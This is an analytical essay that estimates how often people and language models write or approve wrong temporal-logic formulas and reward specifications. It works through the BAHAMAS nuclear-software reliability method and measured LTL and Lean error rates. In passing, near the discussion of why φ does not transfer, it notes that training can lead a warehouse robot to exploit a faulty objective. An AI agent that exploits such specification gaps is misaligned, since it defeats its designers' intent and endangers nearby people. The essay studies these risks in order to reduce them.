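By 2026 it had become common for a language model to draft the formula and a person to review and approve it. The probability that a wrong formula is approved is the model's error rate multiplied by the probability that the person approves a draft when it is wrong.

The first number varies widely and goes out of date quickly. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems into LTL. The model was good at finding the propositions but often missed timing that the English only implied. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on TLA+, a specification language that Amazon and Microsoft have used, and concluded that the models were not reliable without expert oversight.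 Most of the 30 were open-weight models, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems at the end of 2026.

Models can also copy errors from the material they are given. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave three models a written requirement together with a program that implemented it incorrectly. People graded 50 specifications from each model and judged 41 of the 150 correct and 48 "misled". If a specification copies the program's error, checking the program against it will not reveal that error. A company that wants a formula to test its robot should therefore not show the model the robot's existing code.

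The second number, the person's failure probability, is harder to find. In *AuXSpec*, the reviewers found 12 of the 14 known specification errors. The resulting miss rate of 14% is too low, because it leaves out any errors that both the reviewers and the attempted proofs missed. A better estimate uses only the five errors that the attempted proofs exposed. The reviewers found three of these, for a miss rate of 40%. Five errors are far too few for a reliable HEP, but the result is closer to high dependence than to low.

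Expert reviewers also miss errors. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it needed "if and only if" to be correct. A one-way implication would accept a program that left out some shared elements or one that added extra elements, depending on its direction. Across the full evaluation, automatic tests, which include checking whether a specification rejects deliberately altered outputs, found five faulty or mislabelled specifications that the human labellers had missed.

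People who don't know temporal logic need another way to judge a draft formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) considers two. The model can explain which part of the formula expresses which part of the requirement, or a separate program, ltl2timeline, can turn the formula into a picture of events over time. The picture seems to deserve more credit. A model that has written U for "weak until" may explain the formula as if U had the weak meaning, and the explanation will then match the requirement even though the formula does not. A correct drawing program works from the formula alone, so its picture can differ from the model's mistaken reading.

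*Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) found that students who wrote specifications with ChatGPT's help did not trust it blindly. Those who used little of its output produced better specifications. Measurements of how much the students' text differed from ChatGPT's confirmed their accounts. But stronger students may have needed less help, so the result does not show that copying caused the errors.

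None of these studies measures how often a person approves a wrong LTL formula from a model, and that rate may change as models improve. Swain and Guttmann gave little credit to routine inspection rounds in nuclear plants because the work is passive and the inspector doesn't expect to find anything wrong. Approving formulas from a model that is nearly always right is similar work. If a model gets 2% of formulas wrong and the person misses half of those, a project with 40 formulas still has a 33% chance of containing at least one error, assuming the errors are independent.

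A company can measure the reviewer's failure probability directly by planting known errors in the drafts and counting how many the reviewer approves. It should plant dropped operators, misread operators and missing requirements, and count each kind separately. Until it has those counts, the simulator results and the *AuXSpec* review support assuming high dependence for slips and complete dependence for errors the reviewer has no independent way to notice.

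## A published case: THERP applied to software requirements

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have applied the whole procedure to software requirements, from picking rows in THERP to crediting reviewers. Their method is BAHAMAS, short for Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Reliability Analysis of Software. Bao, Shorthill and Zhang (2020), in *Redundancy-guided System-theoretic Hazard and Reliability Analysis*, used it to estimate the probability that a team leaves an error in the requirements for one component of a nuclear safety system. Their main result was 0.000304, or about one set of requirements in 3,300.

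Based on the rows in THERP's tables, the robot project's 25 requirements had a 33% chance of containing at least one slip before anyone checked them. That is about a thousand times the probability for the nuclear requirements after review, although both estimates rely heavily on the same default of 0.003. The nuclear probability before review is 0.012, so a factor of roughly 27 comes from how the analysts chose and counted the tasks, and a factor of 40 from how much they assumed review would reduce the probability.

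### Why the method starts with the developers

The component belongs to a reactor trip system, which shuts a reactor down when readings such as pressure or coolant flow leave their safe limits. In each of the system's four redundant divisions, bistable processors compare the readings with the limits and send a trip signal if a reading is outside them. The failure of interest is that the processors send no signal when the reactor should be shut down.

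The researchers had design documents for such a system but no public information about its code. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Novel Reliability Analysis of Software* that most ways of estimating software reliability need test data or details of the code, and that risk analysts had not agreed on any of them. An earlier model, presented by Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2018) in *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model for Quantifying the Probability of Software*, was based on the development process instead, but its demonstration relied on expert judgment for the probabilities. BAHAMAS was an attempt to get at least some of those probabilities from HRA.

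The argument for doing so starts from the fact that software, unlike a pump, does not wear out. If it behaves in an unwanted way, it contains a fault, and most faults come from mistakes that people made while developing it. HRA estimates the probability of human mistakes, so it should be able to estimate the probability of a fault. The claim about where faults come from is convincing, and it applies equally to a formula in an agent's objective. Whether HRA can estimate the probability of a fault depends on whether it has probabilities for the right mistakes. In *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021), the researchers cautiously say that HRA can model software failures and "roughly" estimate them.

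### Eight tasks and their reviewers

Bao and colleagues had no real development plan to study, so they condensed several engineering standards into eight tasks. They assumed that everyone has the necessary training and that working conditions are optimal. An engineer, an engineering leader and the project manager perform the first five tasks together, and the client reviews the results. The engineer performs the last three alone, and the leader and the manager both review them.

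For the group's tasks they used THERP's row for diagnosing an abnormal event within 60 minutes, which has an HEP of 0.0001. They reasoned that defining requirements also involves diagnosing a situation, and that an hour is a reasonable length for a meeting about a system's scope or purpose. They found no suitable row for the engineer's tasks, so they applied the default of 0.003 twice, once for omissions and once for commissions. The probability of making at least one of the two errors is

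0.003 + 0.003 − 0.003 × 0.003 = 0.005991.

They also assumed that each task depends on the one before it. In THERP, dependence also applies after a success, which makes the next failure less likely. An HEP of N then falls to 19N/20 under low dependence, 6N/7 under moderate dependence and N/2 under high dependence.

Bao and colleagues calculated results for three levels of review quality. In the "medium" case, which represents nuclear safety software in general, every reviewer has moderate dependence on the person whose work they check. The "specific" case represents the trip system and uses the reviewer levels in the table. The last three columns show how many errors each task contributes per million sets of requirements.

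| Task | HEP | Dependence on previous task | Reviewers, specific case | Before review | After review, medium | After review, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the scope | 0.0001 | Zero | Low | 100 | 14 | 5 |
| 2. Define the purpose | 0.0001 | High | Low | 50 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 3. Define the parameters of operation | 0.0001 | High | Low | 50 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 4. Define interfaces | 0.0001 | High | Low | 50 | 7 | 2.5 |
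| 5. Identify applicable codes and standards | 0.0001 | Moderate | Moderate | 86 | 12 | 12 |
| 6. Define the quality assurance and testing plan | 0.005991 | High | Moderate, moderate | 2,996 | 66 | 66 |
| 7. Create technical specifications | 0.005991 | High | Low, moderate | 2,996 | 66 | 25 |
| 8. Communicate design specifications | 0.005991 | Low | Low, moderate | 5,691 | 125 | 47 |
| Total | | | | 12,018 | 304 | 162 |

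The medium case is easy to reproduce by hand. Before review, the five group tasks contribute

0.0001 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 6/7) = 0.000336,

and the engineer's three tasks contribute

0.005991 × (1/2 + 1/2 + 19/20) = 0.01168.

A reviewer is as likely to make an error as the person who did the task, so N is the same for both. Under moderate dependence, the client misses an error in one of the group's tasks with probability (1 + 6 × 0.0001) / 7, or 0.143. Each reviewer of the engineer's tasks misses an error with probability (1 + 6 × 0.005991) / 7, or 0.148, and both miss it with probability 0.148², or 0.0219. The total is then

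0.000336 × 0.143 + 0.01168 × 0.0219 = 0.000048 + 0.000256 = 0.000304.

The same steps give 0.000162 for the specific case. Assigning low dependence to every reviewer reproduces the published value of 0.0000531 for the "high" case. The three cases therefore differ only in how independent the reviewers are.

### Why the result is so low

In the medium case, review reduces the probability from 0.012 to 0.000304, and the size of that reduction is an assumption. The simulator results and the review in *AuXSpec* suggested high dependence as a starting point for slips. If every reviewer in the table had high dependence, the result would be 0.0031, ten times the published value.

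The leader and the manager also probably could not catch a misunderstanding, because they belong to the group that defined the purpose of the software in task 2. If the group misunderstood the client, they will check the engineer's specifications against their own wrong idea of what the client wanted and find no discrepancy. The client's review of the first five tasks is a better safeguard because the client knows things that the group does not.

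The diagnosis row has a large effect too. The engineer's three tasks account for 84% of the final result, and the group's five tasks, where a team would be most likely to misunderstand what the software should do, account for only 16%. With an HEP of 0.005991 for all eight tasks, the result would be 0.0032, again about ten times higher. The row is an especially poor fit for task 5, because overlooking a standard is an ordinary omission. It is easier to defend for task 2, because engineers have been building trip systems for decades and know what they are for. It would be harder to defend for a company that has not decided whether one delivery can cover three orders.

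The biggest difficulty is that each task has only one HEP, however much work it involves. Creating technical specifications would have the same HEP whether the document contained five requirements or 500. Shorthill and colleagues accept this limit, pointing out that analysts do not apply HRA to every keystroke, and so treat an HEP as the probability that a task contains some unknown number of errors. But THERP's default applies to a single error, such as leaving one item out of a procedure. If 0.005991 applied to each of 25 requirements independently, the probability of at least one error in the specifications before review would be 14% rather than 0.6%.

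Dependence between tasks lowers the result further, by reducing the total before review from 0.0185 to 0.012. Some of this reduction makes sense, since a team that has understood a system's scope will probably understand its purpose. But the model also halves the probability of an error in the testing plan because the group succeeded in identifying the relevant standards. In the model, the group does so 9,999 times out of 10,000, so its success is hardly evidence about the engineer.

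### From faults to failures

An error in the requirements does not always cause the trip system to fail, so Bao and colleagues used a Bayesian belief network to relate the probability of an error to the probability of a failure. This is a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. In their very simple network, the processor contains a fault if anyone makes an uncorrected error while writing the requirements or the software for any part of it.

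For writing the software, THERP gave them 0.00228 in the medium case. They used the same pair of probabilities for every part and obtained a fault probability of 0.0103, which is what four parts would give:

1 − [(1 − 0.000304)(1 − 0.00228)]⁴ = 0.0103.

They then needed the probability that a faulty processor fails when the plant needs it. They assumed that the failure probability is proportional to the fault probability,

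failure probability = φ × fault probability,

and estimated φ from the record of similar systems. In data that Chu and colleagues had published, safety software had responded to 4,457 demands without a failure. Bao and colleagues combined this record with a prior, a distribution expressing what they believed before seeing the data. Its peak was at 0.0001, the upper limit for the most demanding safety level in the international standard IEC 61508. The result was a mean failure probability of 0.000204 per demand for safety software in general, so φ was 0.000204 / 0.0103, or 0.0198. In other words, about one faulty processor in 50 would fail on a given demand.

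The last step was to repeat the fault calculation for the trip system with the reviewers of the specific case. This gave a fault probability of 0.00943 and a failure probability of 0.0198 × 0.00943, or 0.000187. Written as a single line, the calculation is

0.000204 × (0.00943 / 0.0103) = 0.000187.

The HEPs affect this result only through the ratio in brackets, which is about 0.92. Bao and colleagues had no information about a particular development process, so they assumed the same tasks for the trip system and for safety software in general. The ratio differs from 1 only because they judged some of the trip system's reviewers to be more independent.

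An error that affects both fault probabilities alike therefore has almost no effect on the failure probability. If the probabilities for requirements and for software development were all ten times higher, the failure probability would be 0.000188 instead of 0.000187. In Shorthill and colleagues' 2021 paper, the fault probabilities were about 25% higher, at 0.01285 and 0.01179, which is consistent with counting five parts instead of four. The failure probability was still 0.000187, because φ was lower by the same proportion.

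This is useful to anyone who only wants the failure probability. Bao and colleagues say that BAHAMAS should give consistent results with any HRA method, even though the methods produce different HEPs for the same task. The ratio makes that plausible if the analyst uses one method throughout. For the same reason, a believable failure probability is not evidence that 0.000304 is right for requirements. Even if the trip system's requirements contained no errors, its failure probability would fall only to 0.000175.

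Nearly all the information comes from the 4,457 demands. A common rule of thumb for a record with no failures is to add one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials. That gives 1 / 4,459, or 0.000224, which is close to the 0.000204 that Bao and colleagues started from.

The 2020 report and the 2021 paper both state that the results fit the most demanding level of IEC 61508, but the total failure probability of 0.000187 is above that level's limit of 0.0001. The researchers assumed that 5% of failures would affect all the processors at once. Only the probability of these common failures, 0.0000093, is below the limit; the probability of the rest is 0.000177. Agreement with the standard would not have been strong evidence anyway, since the researchers had used its limit to choose the prior.

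Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The 4,457 demands concern whole systems, so the result is probably too high for a single component. The estimate still needed an uncertainty range. They had yet to validate the effect of a central assumption, that a system's reliability can be predicted by comparing its development with that of similar systems. They also describe THERP as "aging" and suggest another HRA method might suit software development better.

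This φ would not apply to the warehouse robot. Bao and colleagues warn that it is valid only for the same type of software and the same HRA method. Many faults in a trip system are harmless because other parts of the system compensate for them. For example, a wrong limit for coolant flow might not matter, because low flow also affects another quantity that would trigger a shutdown. The robot has only one safety formula, and if its G is missing, nothing else keeps the robot and the people apart. Training can also lead the robot to exploit a fault, as it would with the clearance button. The probability that a wrong formula causes unwanted behaviour could therefore be far above one in 50.

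### The version since 2024

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) still described the method as scaling a known failure rate. In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculate the failure probability directly from the HEPs, so a mistake in the HEPs now changes the result instead of cancelling out.

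The new version divides development into six stages: concept, requirements, design, implementation, testing, and installation and maintenance. The analyst lists the tasks in each stage and chooses the kinds of error that could affect each task. The HEPs are lognormal distributions instead of single values:

| Kind of error | Median | Error factor | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.0001 | 30 | 0.00085 |
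| Diagnosis, simple task | 0.00001 | 30 | 0.000085 |
| Omission only, or commission only | 0.003 | 5 | 0.0048 |
| Omission or commission | 0.006 | 5 | 0.0097 |
| Diagnosis, omission or commission | 0.0067 | 4.7 | 0.0104 |

Using distributions is an improvement, partly because it shows how much the 2020 calculation depended on medians. Replacing the medians with means in the 2020 calculation for the medium case raises the result from 0.000304 to about 0.00084, and the share from the group's five tasks rises from 16% to nearly half.

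But the medians of the distributions are unchanged. A task that involves understanding a problem and writing something down has a median error probability of 0.0067, compared with 0.006 for the writing alone, so the risk of misunderstanding still adds very little. For simple tasks, the median for diagnosis is only 0.00001, or one error in 100,000. Shorthill and colleagues compare this with THERP's row for a diagnosis that takes about a day, and concede that reducing the HEP for the extra time may be unrealistic.

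They handle review differently as well. They add the HEPs of all the tasks in a stage to get the probability that the stage introduces a defect. The probability that a defect of a certain type remains after review is then

P(defect introduced) × G × e^(−4 × TC × R).

G is the share of defects that belong to that type. R is the average number of reviews per task, and TC is the "trigger coverage", which runs from 0 to 1. Triggers come from Orthogonal Defect Classification, IBM's published scheme for sorting software defects. A trigger is something that reveals a defect, such as checking whether the design conforms to the requirements or thinking about rare situations. The scheme has nine triggers for reviews of documents and code and 12 for testing. If reviewers use half of the relevant triggers, TC is 0.5.

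With full coverage, one review multiplies the probability of a remaining defect by e^(−4), or 0.018, and two reviews multiply it by e^(−8), leaving about one defect in 3,000. In the 2020 calculation, two reviewers of the engineer's work left one error in 46 under moderate dependence and about one in 320 under low dependence. The new formula has no term for dependence, so the second review removes 98% of the remaining defects, just as the first did, even if both reviewers mistakenly believe that U means "weak until".

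These are not extreme inputs. The example in the user guide lists three design tasks with 2, 2.1 and 2.2 reviews and nearly full coverage. At their mean HEPs, the three tasks together would introduce a defect with probability 0.031, and review would reduce this to less than 0.00001. (The example only illustrates the file format, and is not an analysis of a real system.)

A more thorough review should find more defects, and recording which triggers the reviewers used is better than guessing a level of dependence. But the exponential curve and the number 4 need separate evidence. Shorthill and colleagues say that future research might lead to a different model, and that their results do not include the uncertainty from this choice. To see how much the choice of model could matter, suppose that each of the robot's 40 formulas counts as one task with a mean HEP of 0.0097. The expected number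 of wrong formulas is then 0.39. According to the model, one complete review would reduce this to 0.007. If reviewers missed 40% of the errors, as they did in the very small *AuXSpec* sample, 0.15 would remain, more than 20 times as many.

The last part of the calculation converts defects into failures. Shorthill and colleagues took the mix of defect types from three sets of historical review and test records. They also used two of these sets to estimate the probability that each type leads to each of four failures: the software does not act, acts when it should not, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or acts for too long or too short a time. The classification does cover a missing deadline, most likely as a function or timing defect.

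The evidence is uneven, though. The model uses 375 defects from design reviews for the requirements stage, and the largest group, 107, were documentation defects. The table gives these a probability of 0.25 for each of the four failures, with an uncertainty of 0.25, which is what one would write down with no information. The model also assumes that every remaining defect causes a failure. This assumption is very pessimistic compared with the 2020 calculation, in which only about one faulty processor in 50 failed. It may offset some of the generous credit for review, but there is no reason to think the two would balance.

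Idaho National Laboratory has since turned BAHAMAS into documented code. The *BAHAMAS Calculation* page keeps the same review formula and the assumption that every defect causes a failure. The laboratory's *Defect Introduction* keeps the same distributions and acknowledges that THERP gives no guidance on creating technical documents or code. Shorthill and colleagues had already said in 2024 that they had not readily identified any HRA method designed for software development, and they left the question to future research.

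Wang, Shorthill and colleagues presented an online version at a 2026 conference, in *A Web-Based Tool for Quantitative Risk Assessment of Digital I&C Systems*. It offers a quick assessment by stage and a detailed one by task. They still intend it for cases with little or no test data, which remain common. Liu, Ma and Lane, who worked on a review of nuclear event databases for the NRC, report that operating experience with digital control systems is limited and that failure modes are not classified consistently. Liu and Ma's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, which the NRC published in June 2026, analyzes such data at greater length.

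BAHAMAS may still be useful for comparing plans early in design. An analyst can see which stage contributes most to the total and whether another review would help more on the requirements or on the code. These comparisons only require the HEPs to be right relative to each other. However, the model treats misunderstanding a problem as much rarer than writing something down wrongly, and this is both its most doubtful comparison and the one that matters most for requirements.

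### Other models of the development process

BAHAMAS is one attempt to estimate software errors from the way people work. Carpitella and colleagues made another, also applying THERP to a software project. Anyone who does this faces the same shortage of suitable rows in THERP's tables.

In *Software Reliability Modeling* (1998), Smidts, Stutzke and Stoddard instead listed the ways the development process can fail, concentrating on requirements analysis, and estimated how likely each one is. Their Bayesian framework lets an analyst start with records from partly similar projects and update the estimates as better data arrive. For the robot, one failure might be that nobody asks the company about deadlines. This describes the error better than "omission" does, and a company could check how often it had happened in past projects. Smidts and colleagues said it was unclear how accurate the framework's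 predictions would be.

Robin Bloomfield and Sofia Guerra dispensed with HEPs altogether in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments* (2002). In their "barrier model", each phase of development introduces some faults and detects others, and the faults that get past every barrier are still there at release. If a phase begins with F faults, introduces I more and detects a fraction d of them, the number that remain is

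(F + I) × (1 − d).

Suppose the engineer's English sentences for the robot contain two faults, translating them into LTL adds three, and review finds 60% of the total. Two faults would then remain. The structure of this model is much like that of the 2024 version of BAHAMAS, but the quantities are numbers of faults, so a longer specification has more. Bloomfield and Guerra calibrated several versions of this model with published data and with records from a company that built safety-critical systems, then compared how well they predicted. Researchers can measure I and d in finished projects, whereas the 0.0001 for defining a system's purpose came from a table about control-room crews.

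## Measured error rates in reading and writing formal specifications

Researchers have measured how often people make mistakes when they translate an English sentence into temporal logic or judge a formula that someone else wrote. Others have audited published collections of formal statements for errors. Unlike the plant tables, these studies count errors and opportunities for error in the kind of task the robot's engineer does. The error rates are far above THERP's 0.003, and even researchers who knew LTL got about three in ten formulas wrong.

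### Writing a formula from a sentence

Greenman and colleagues ran their study of LTL in four rounds. They used the first, with 90 students, to find questions that people often get wrong. In the second, 57 students who had attended four lectures on LTL each translated five English sentences into formulas. In the third, 29 researchers translated two sentences each. All had encountered LTL before, and 22 worked at least partly in formal methods. In the fourth, 11 students translated five sentences each while explaining their reasoning aloud.

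Most of the sentences described a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. In one of them, the red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. A correct answer is

¬Red U (Red ∧ X G ¬Red)

where X means "in the next state". One researcher wrote

F(Red ∧ X G ¬Red)

This formula requires the red light to be on at some moment and never come on again after that. The light could flash any number of times before then.

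Both groups of students got 47% of their formulas wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. In the second round, 18 of the wrong formulas matched a reasonable reading of the English, though not the one Greenman and colleagues intended. If those count as correct, the students' error rate falls from 47% to about 41%.

Leaving out a G was the most common error, and in every round at least one formula for each sentence lacked a G it needed. The category for missing or unnecessary G's, mostly missing ones, covers 16% of the students' formulas in the second round and 12% of the researchers'. The missing G in the warehouse robot example is therefore a typical error. THERP's HEP for omitting an item is 0.003, a fortieth of the researchers' rate.

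Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later tested more groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Some groups wrote each sentence in both ordinary LTL and a version for traces that end. The table gives the results of both studies as HEPs with 95% Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions. The denominator is always the number of formulas people attempted.

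| Who wrote the formulas | Wrong formulas | HEP | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US logic students, 2021 | 134 of 285 | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.53 |
| US logic students thinking aloud, 2022 | 26 of 55 | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.60 |
| Researchers who had met LTL, 2021 | 16 of 58 | 0.28 | 0.18 to 0.40 |
| UK students on a course about autonomous agents, 2023 and 2024 | 83 of 360 | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.28 |
| Attendees of a symposium on finite-trace logics, 2023 | 32 of 95 | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
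| US embedded-systems students, after reading a textbook | 41 of 62 | 0.66 | 0.54 to 0.77 |
| The same course, after a lecture | 76 of 120 | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.71 |

(The counts in the first three rows follow from the published percentages and numbers of responses.)

The UK students did better than the symposium's experts. The students had attended lectures on both logics and answered the questions as homework. The experts had 15 minutes at a conference, although many finished later, and fewer than half claimed to know the finite-trace version. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues warn against comparing the groups' percentages directly, because the groups did not all receive the same questions.

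The intervals are too narrow because they treat every formula as a separate trial, but people repeat their errors. For example, 24 responses to the sentence "Red is on exactly once" wrongly allowed red to come on earlier, but they came from only 14 people. If each of the 29 researchers in the earlier study had got either both formulas right or both wrong, the effective sample size would be 29, and the interval around 0.28 would widen to between 0.15 and 0.46.

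### Reading and judging a formula

Reading formulas was easier than writing them. When Greenman and colleagues showed people a formula and asked for its meaning in English, the students were wrong 23% and 24% of the time in the two rounds. The researchers who took part were wrong in about 13 of 87 cases, an HEP of 0.15 with an interval of 0.09 to 0.24. Participants at the symposium were wrong in 19 of 96 cases, an HEP of 0.20.

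The "until" misconception showed up mainly in reading. Half of the students in the second round, and nine of the 11 in the fourth, took U to have the weak meaning at least once. Two researchers also did, though each saw only three formulas from the pool.

Reviewing a formula is harder than paraphrasing it, because the reviewer must decide whether everything the formula permits is acceptable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults on this task, most of whom did not know formal methods. They used signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can also express time limits and numerical comparisons. Each participant saw 30 set-ups of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a specification for the blue team's movements. The participant had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it. Each correct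 answer earned an extra $0.67.

Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, so the HEP per judgment was 0.55, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.60. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, which is better than the average participant did.

Participants were also more prone to the dangerous error of accepting a faulty specification. They usually recognised valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Someone who reviews the robot's formula G(order → F delivered) in this way will think of a prompt delivery, see that the formula permits it, and approve.

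Siu and colleagues showed people specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but there were only 13 of them, and they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Scores varied more from person to person than chance would explain. If everyone had been equally likely to answer correctly, the scores over 30 questions would have had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, but the actual standard deviation was 20 points. If a company relies on one reviewer, its error rate therefore also depends on whom it picks, and an average HEP does not show this variation.

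### Reward functions

Most reinforcement learning objectives are reward functions, not logical formulas, but there is less evidence about error rates for reward functions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes ten published projects in which researchers trained agents to drive. Researchers from eight of the projects explained how they had designed the reward, and all eight teams had used trial and error. They chose some quantities to reward, trained the agent, and adjusted the weights until it behaved acceptably. Only one of the ten publications fully described its reward function and the related settings.

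Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the consequences of this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They found that an expert can overfit a reward function, so that it works for the learning algorithm the expert tried but not for others, or write one that specifies the wrong task.

An error count from this kind of work would not be comparable with an HEP for writing a formula. Someone who retrains the agent after every change has already caught many errors by the time they settle on a reward function, so the count would depend on both how often people make errors and how often they correct them. Errors are also harder to define for reward functions, because the same function may lead one algorithm to good behaviour and another to bad behaviour, whereas two formulas are either equivalent or not.

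### Audits of formal theorem statements

Mathematicians have produced much more evidence about experienced people working without a time limit. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Checking does not establish whether a statement expresses the intended theorem, so a wrong statement can remain in a collection for years until auditors count the errors.

MiniF2F is a collection of 488 competition problems, each written in both English and a formal language, that AI developers use to test theorem provers. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all of them and found errors in about 40% of the formal statements. They counted a statement as an error if it was false, left out part of the problem, or added a helpful assumption. For example, one problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two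 sides are equal, but the formal version included only the inequality. Sixteen of the statements, or about 3%, were impossible to prove, one of them because a pair of brackets was missing.

*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports a similar rate for ProofNet, a collection of university-level exercises. The auditors read every statement, looked for counterexamples, and ran an automatic prover to see whether its proofs relied on flaws in the statements. After three passes, they found mistakes in 118 of 371 entries, or 32%. Converting the collection to a newer version of Lean may have introduced some of these mistakes.

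Those collections were built for testing AI, and their writers may not have taken great care. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) had good reason to be careful with *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Over ten months, they wrote formal versions of the main results of 50 papers from the Annals, a leading mathematics journal. Most of the papers had results that were easy to state in Lean. People with experience of Lean then reviewed each statement in depth, looking for missing assumptions and incorrect special cases. After this review, AI models audited the files and found mistakes in 11 of the 50.

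The 11 mistakes give an error rate of 22%, with an interval of 13% to 35%, for statements that had already passed an expert review. The rate before review must have been at least as high. Browning and colleagues don't say how serious the mistakes were.

In another seven papers, the audit found that the published theorem itself was false because it lacked an assumption. Most of these gaps were trivial, such as a formula that fails when a number is zero. As with the robot's missing deadline, a perfect translation of the source would still have been wrong.

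Counts from larger collections are harder to interpret. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that contributors to the collection of that name had fixed 291 wrong statements out of 7,559. Browning and colleagues report 511 fixes and 3,604 statements for the same collection. These figures give rates of 4% and 14%, but neither is a human error probability, because a statement can need more than one fix and nobody knows how many errors remain. In addition, more than a third of the 7,559 entries are small supporting statements and tests, and contributors have used AI tools to write most of the recent ones. The types of error are still informative. About 83% of the 291 were translation errors, where the formal version did not match an accurate, explicit source.

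Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, also warn readers not to treat their totals as error rates. Their automatic checks of about 10,000 problems raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with proof of a fault, but many of the problems were versions of the same ones.

Measured error rates also depend on how strict the auditor is. For *Fyan* (2026), people rechecked 300 formal statements already labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their source. They changed 56 labels from "consistent" to "inconsistent" and none the other way, partly because they used a stricter criterion. In *SemantEq* (2026), a review changed 102 labels from "equivalent" to "non-equivalent", but the reviewers looked only at pairs labelled equivalent, so labels could change only in that direction.

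Formalising a theorem is like writing an objective mainly because in both tasks someone turns an idea into an exact statement, and the available software can check almost everything about that statement except whether it expresses the idea. Formalising a theorem is easier in that a mathematician starts from a precise written sentence, while the company has not decided whether one delivery can cover three orders. It can be harder because a theorem may depend on dozens of definitions from a large library, while the robot's formulas use a handful of symbols.

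Everyday sentences translated into a simpler logic are closer to the robot's requirements. FOLIO pairs such sentences with translations into first-order logic, which has "for all" and "there exists" but no operators for time. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) cites a finding that about 11% of FOLIO's validation set had wrong or incomplete translations. For example, the translation of a sentence about students who are not in summer camp leaves out the "not".

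### Comparison with the tables

The engineer in the comparison of HRA methods had taken a course in LTL and used it for three months. That experience falls somewhere between the logic students, with an HEP of 0.47, and the researchers, with 0.28. For that engineer the methods gave these HEPs per formula:

| Method | HEP | Compared with the researchers' 0.28 (0.18 to 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| THERP | 0.012 | 23 times lower |
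| INTENT | 0.028 | 10 times lower |
| SPAR-H, action | 0.057 | 5 times lower |
| HEART, miscellaneous task | 0.15 | About half, just below the interval |
| SPAR-H, diagnosis | 0.67 | More than twice as high |
| HEART, complex task | 0.8 | Almost 3 times as high |

CREAM's range of 0.001 to 0.1 also lies below the measured interval. The closest table value is HEART's 0.16 for a complex task before any adjustment. Its closeness may be luck, because HEART gives 0.8 once the analyst adjusts for inexperience and poor feedback.

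THERP's value may be about right for slips, the only errors it covers, even though it looks the worst of the estimates. Greenman and colleagues had a separate label for formulas that were correct except for missing brackets, which is about the closest their categories come to a pure slip. Two of the 285 student formulas in the second round received this label, giving an HEP of 0.007, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.025. THERP's 0.003 for an omission lies inside that interval. Most of the other wrong formulas used an operator in the wrong place, left one out or assumed something the logic does not provide.

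### Putting a measured rate into BAHAMAS

The 2020 BAHAMAS calculation for the reactor trip system put the probability that an error remains in the requirements at 0.000162. One of its eight tasks, "create technical specifications", is close to writing formulas. Bao and colleagues gave this task an HEP of 0.005991 and assumed that each reviewer is as likely to err as the writer. To test how much the result depends on this HEP, we can replace it with 0.3, a round value between the researchers' 0.28 and the symposium's 0.34, and keep everything else unchanged.

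The method halves the writer's HEP, because the writer has high dependence on the previous task and that task succeeded. One reviewer has low dependence on the writer and the other has moderate dependence:

- Writer: 0.3 / 2 = 0.15
- First reviewer misses the error: (1 + 19 × 0.3) / 20 = 0.335
- Second reviewer misses the error: (1 + 6 × 0.3) / 7 = 0.4

The probability that an error remains after this task is 0.15 × 0.335 × 0.4 = 0.0201. The other seven tasks add 0.000137, for a total of about 0.02. At that rate, an error remains in one set of requirements in 50 instead of one in 6,200. Using 0.28 gives 0.017, and using 0.34 gives 0.028.

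About half of the increase, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the reviewers. If only the writer's HEP rises to 0.3, the total is 0.0014. A more realistic choice might be 0.28 for the writer and 0.15 for the reviewers, the rate Greenman and colleagues measured for researchers reading formulas. The total is then 0.007, still more than 40 times the published value. The reviewers' error rate may be higher than 0.15, since paraphrasing a formula is easier than noticing what it wrongly permits.

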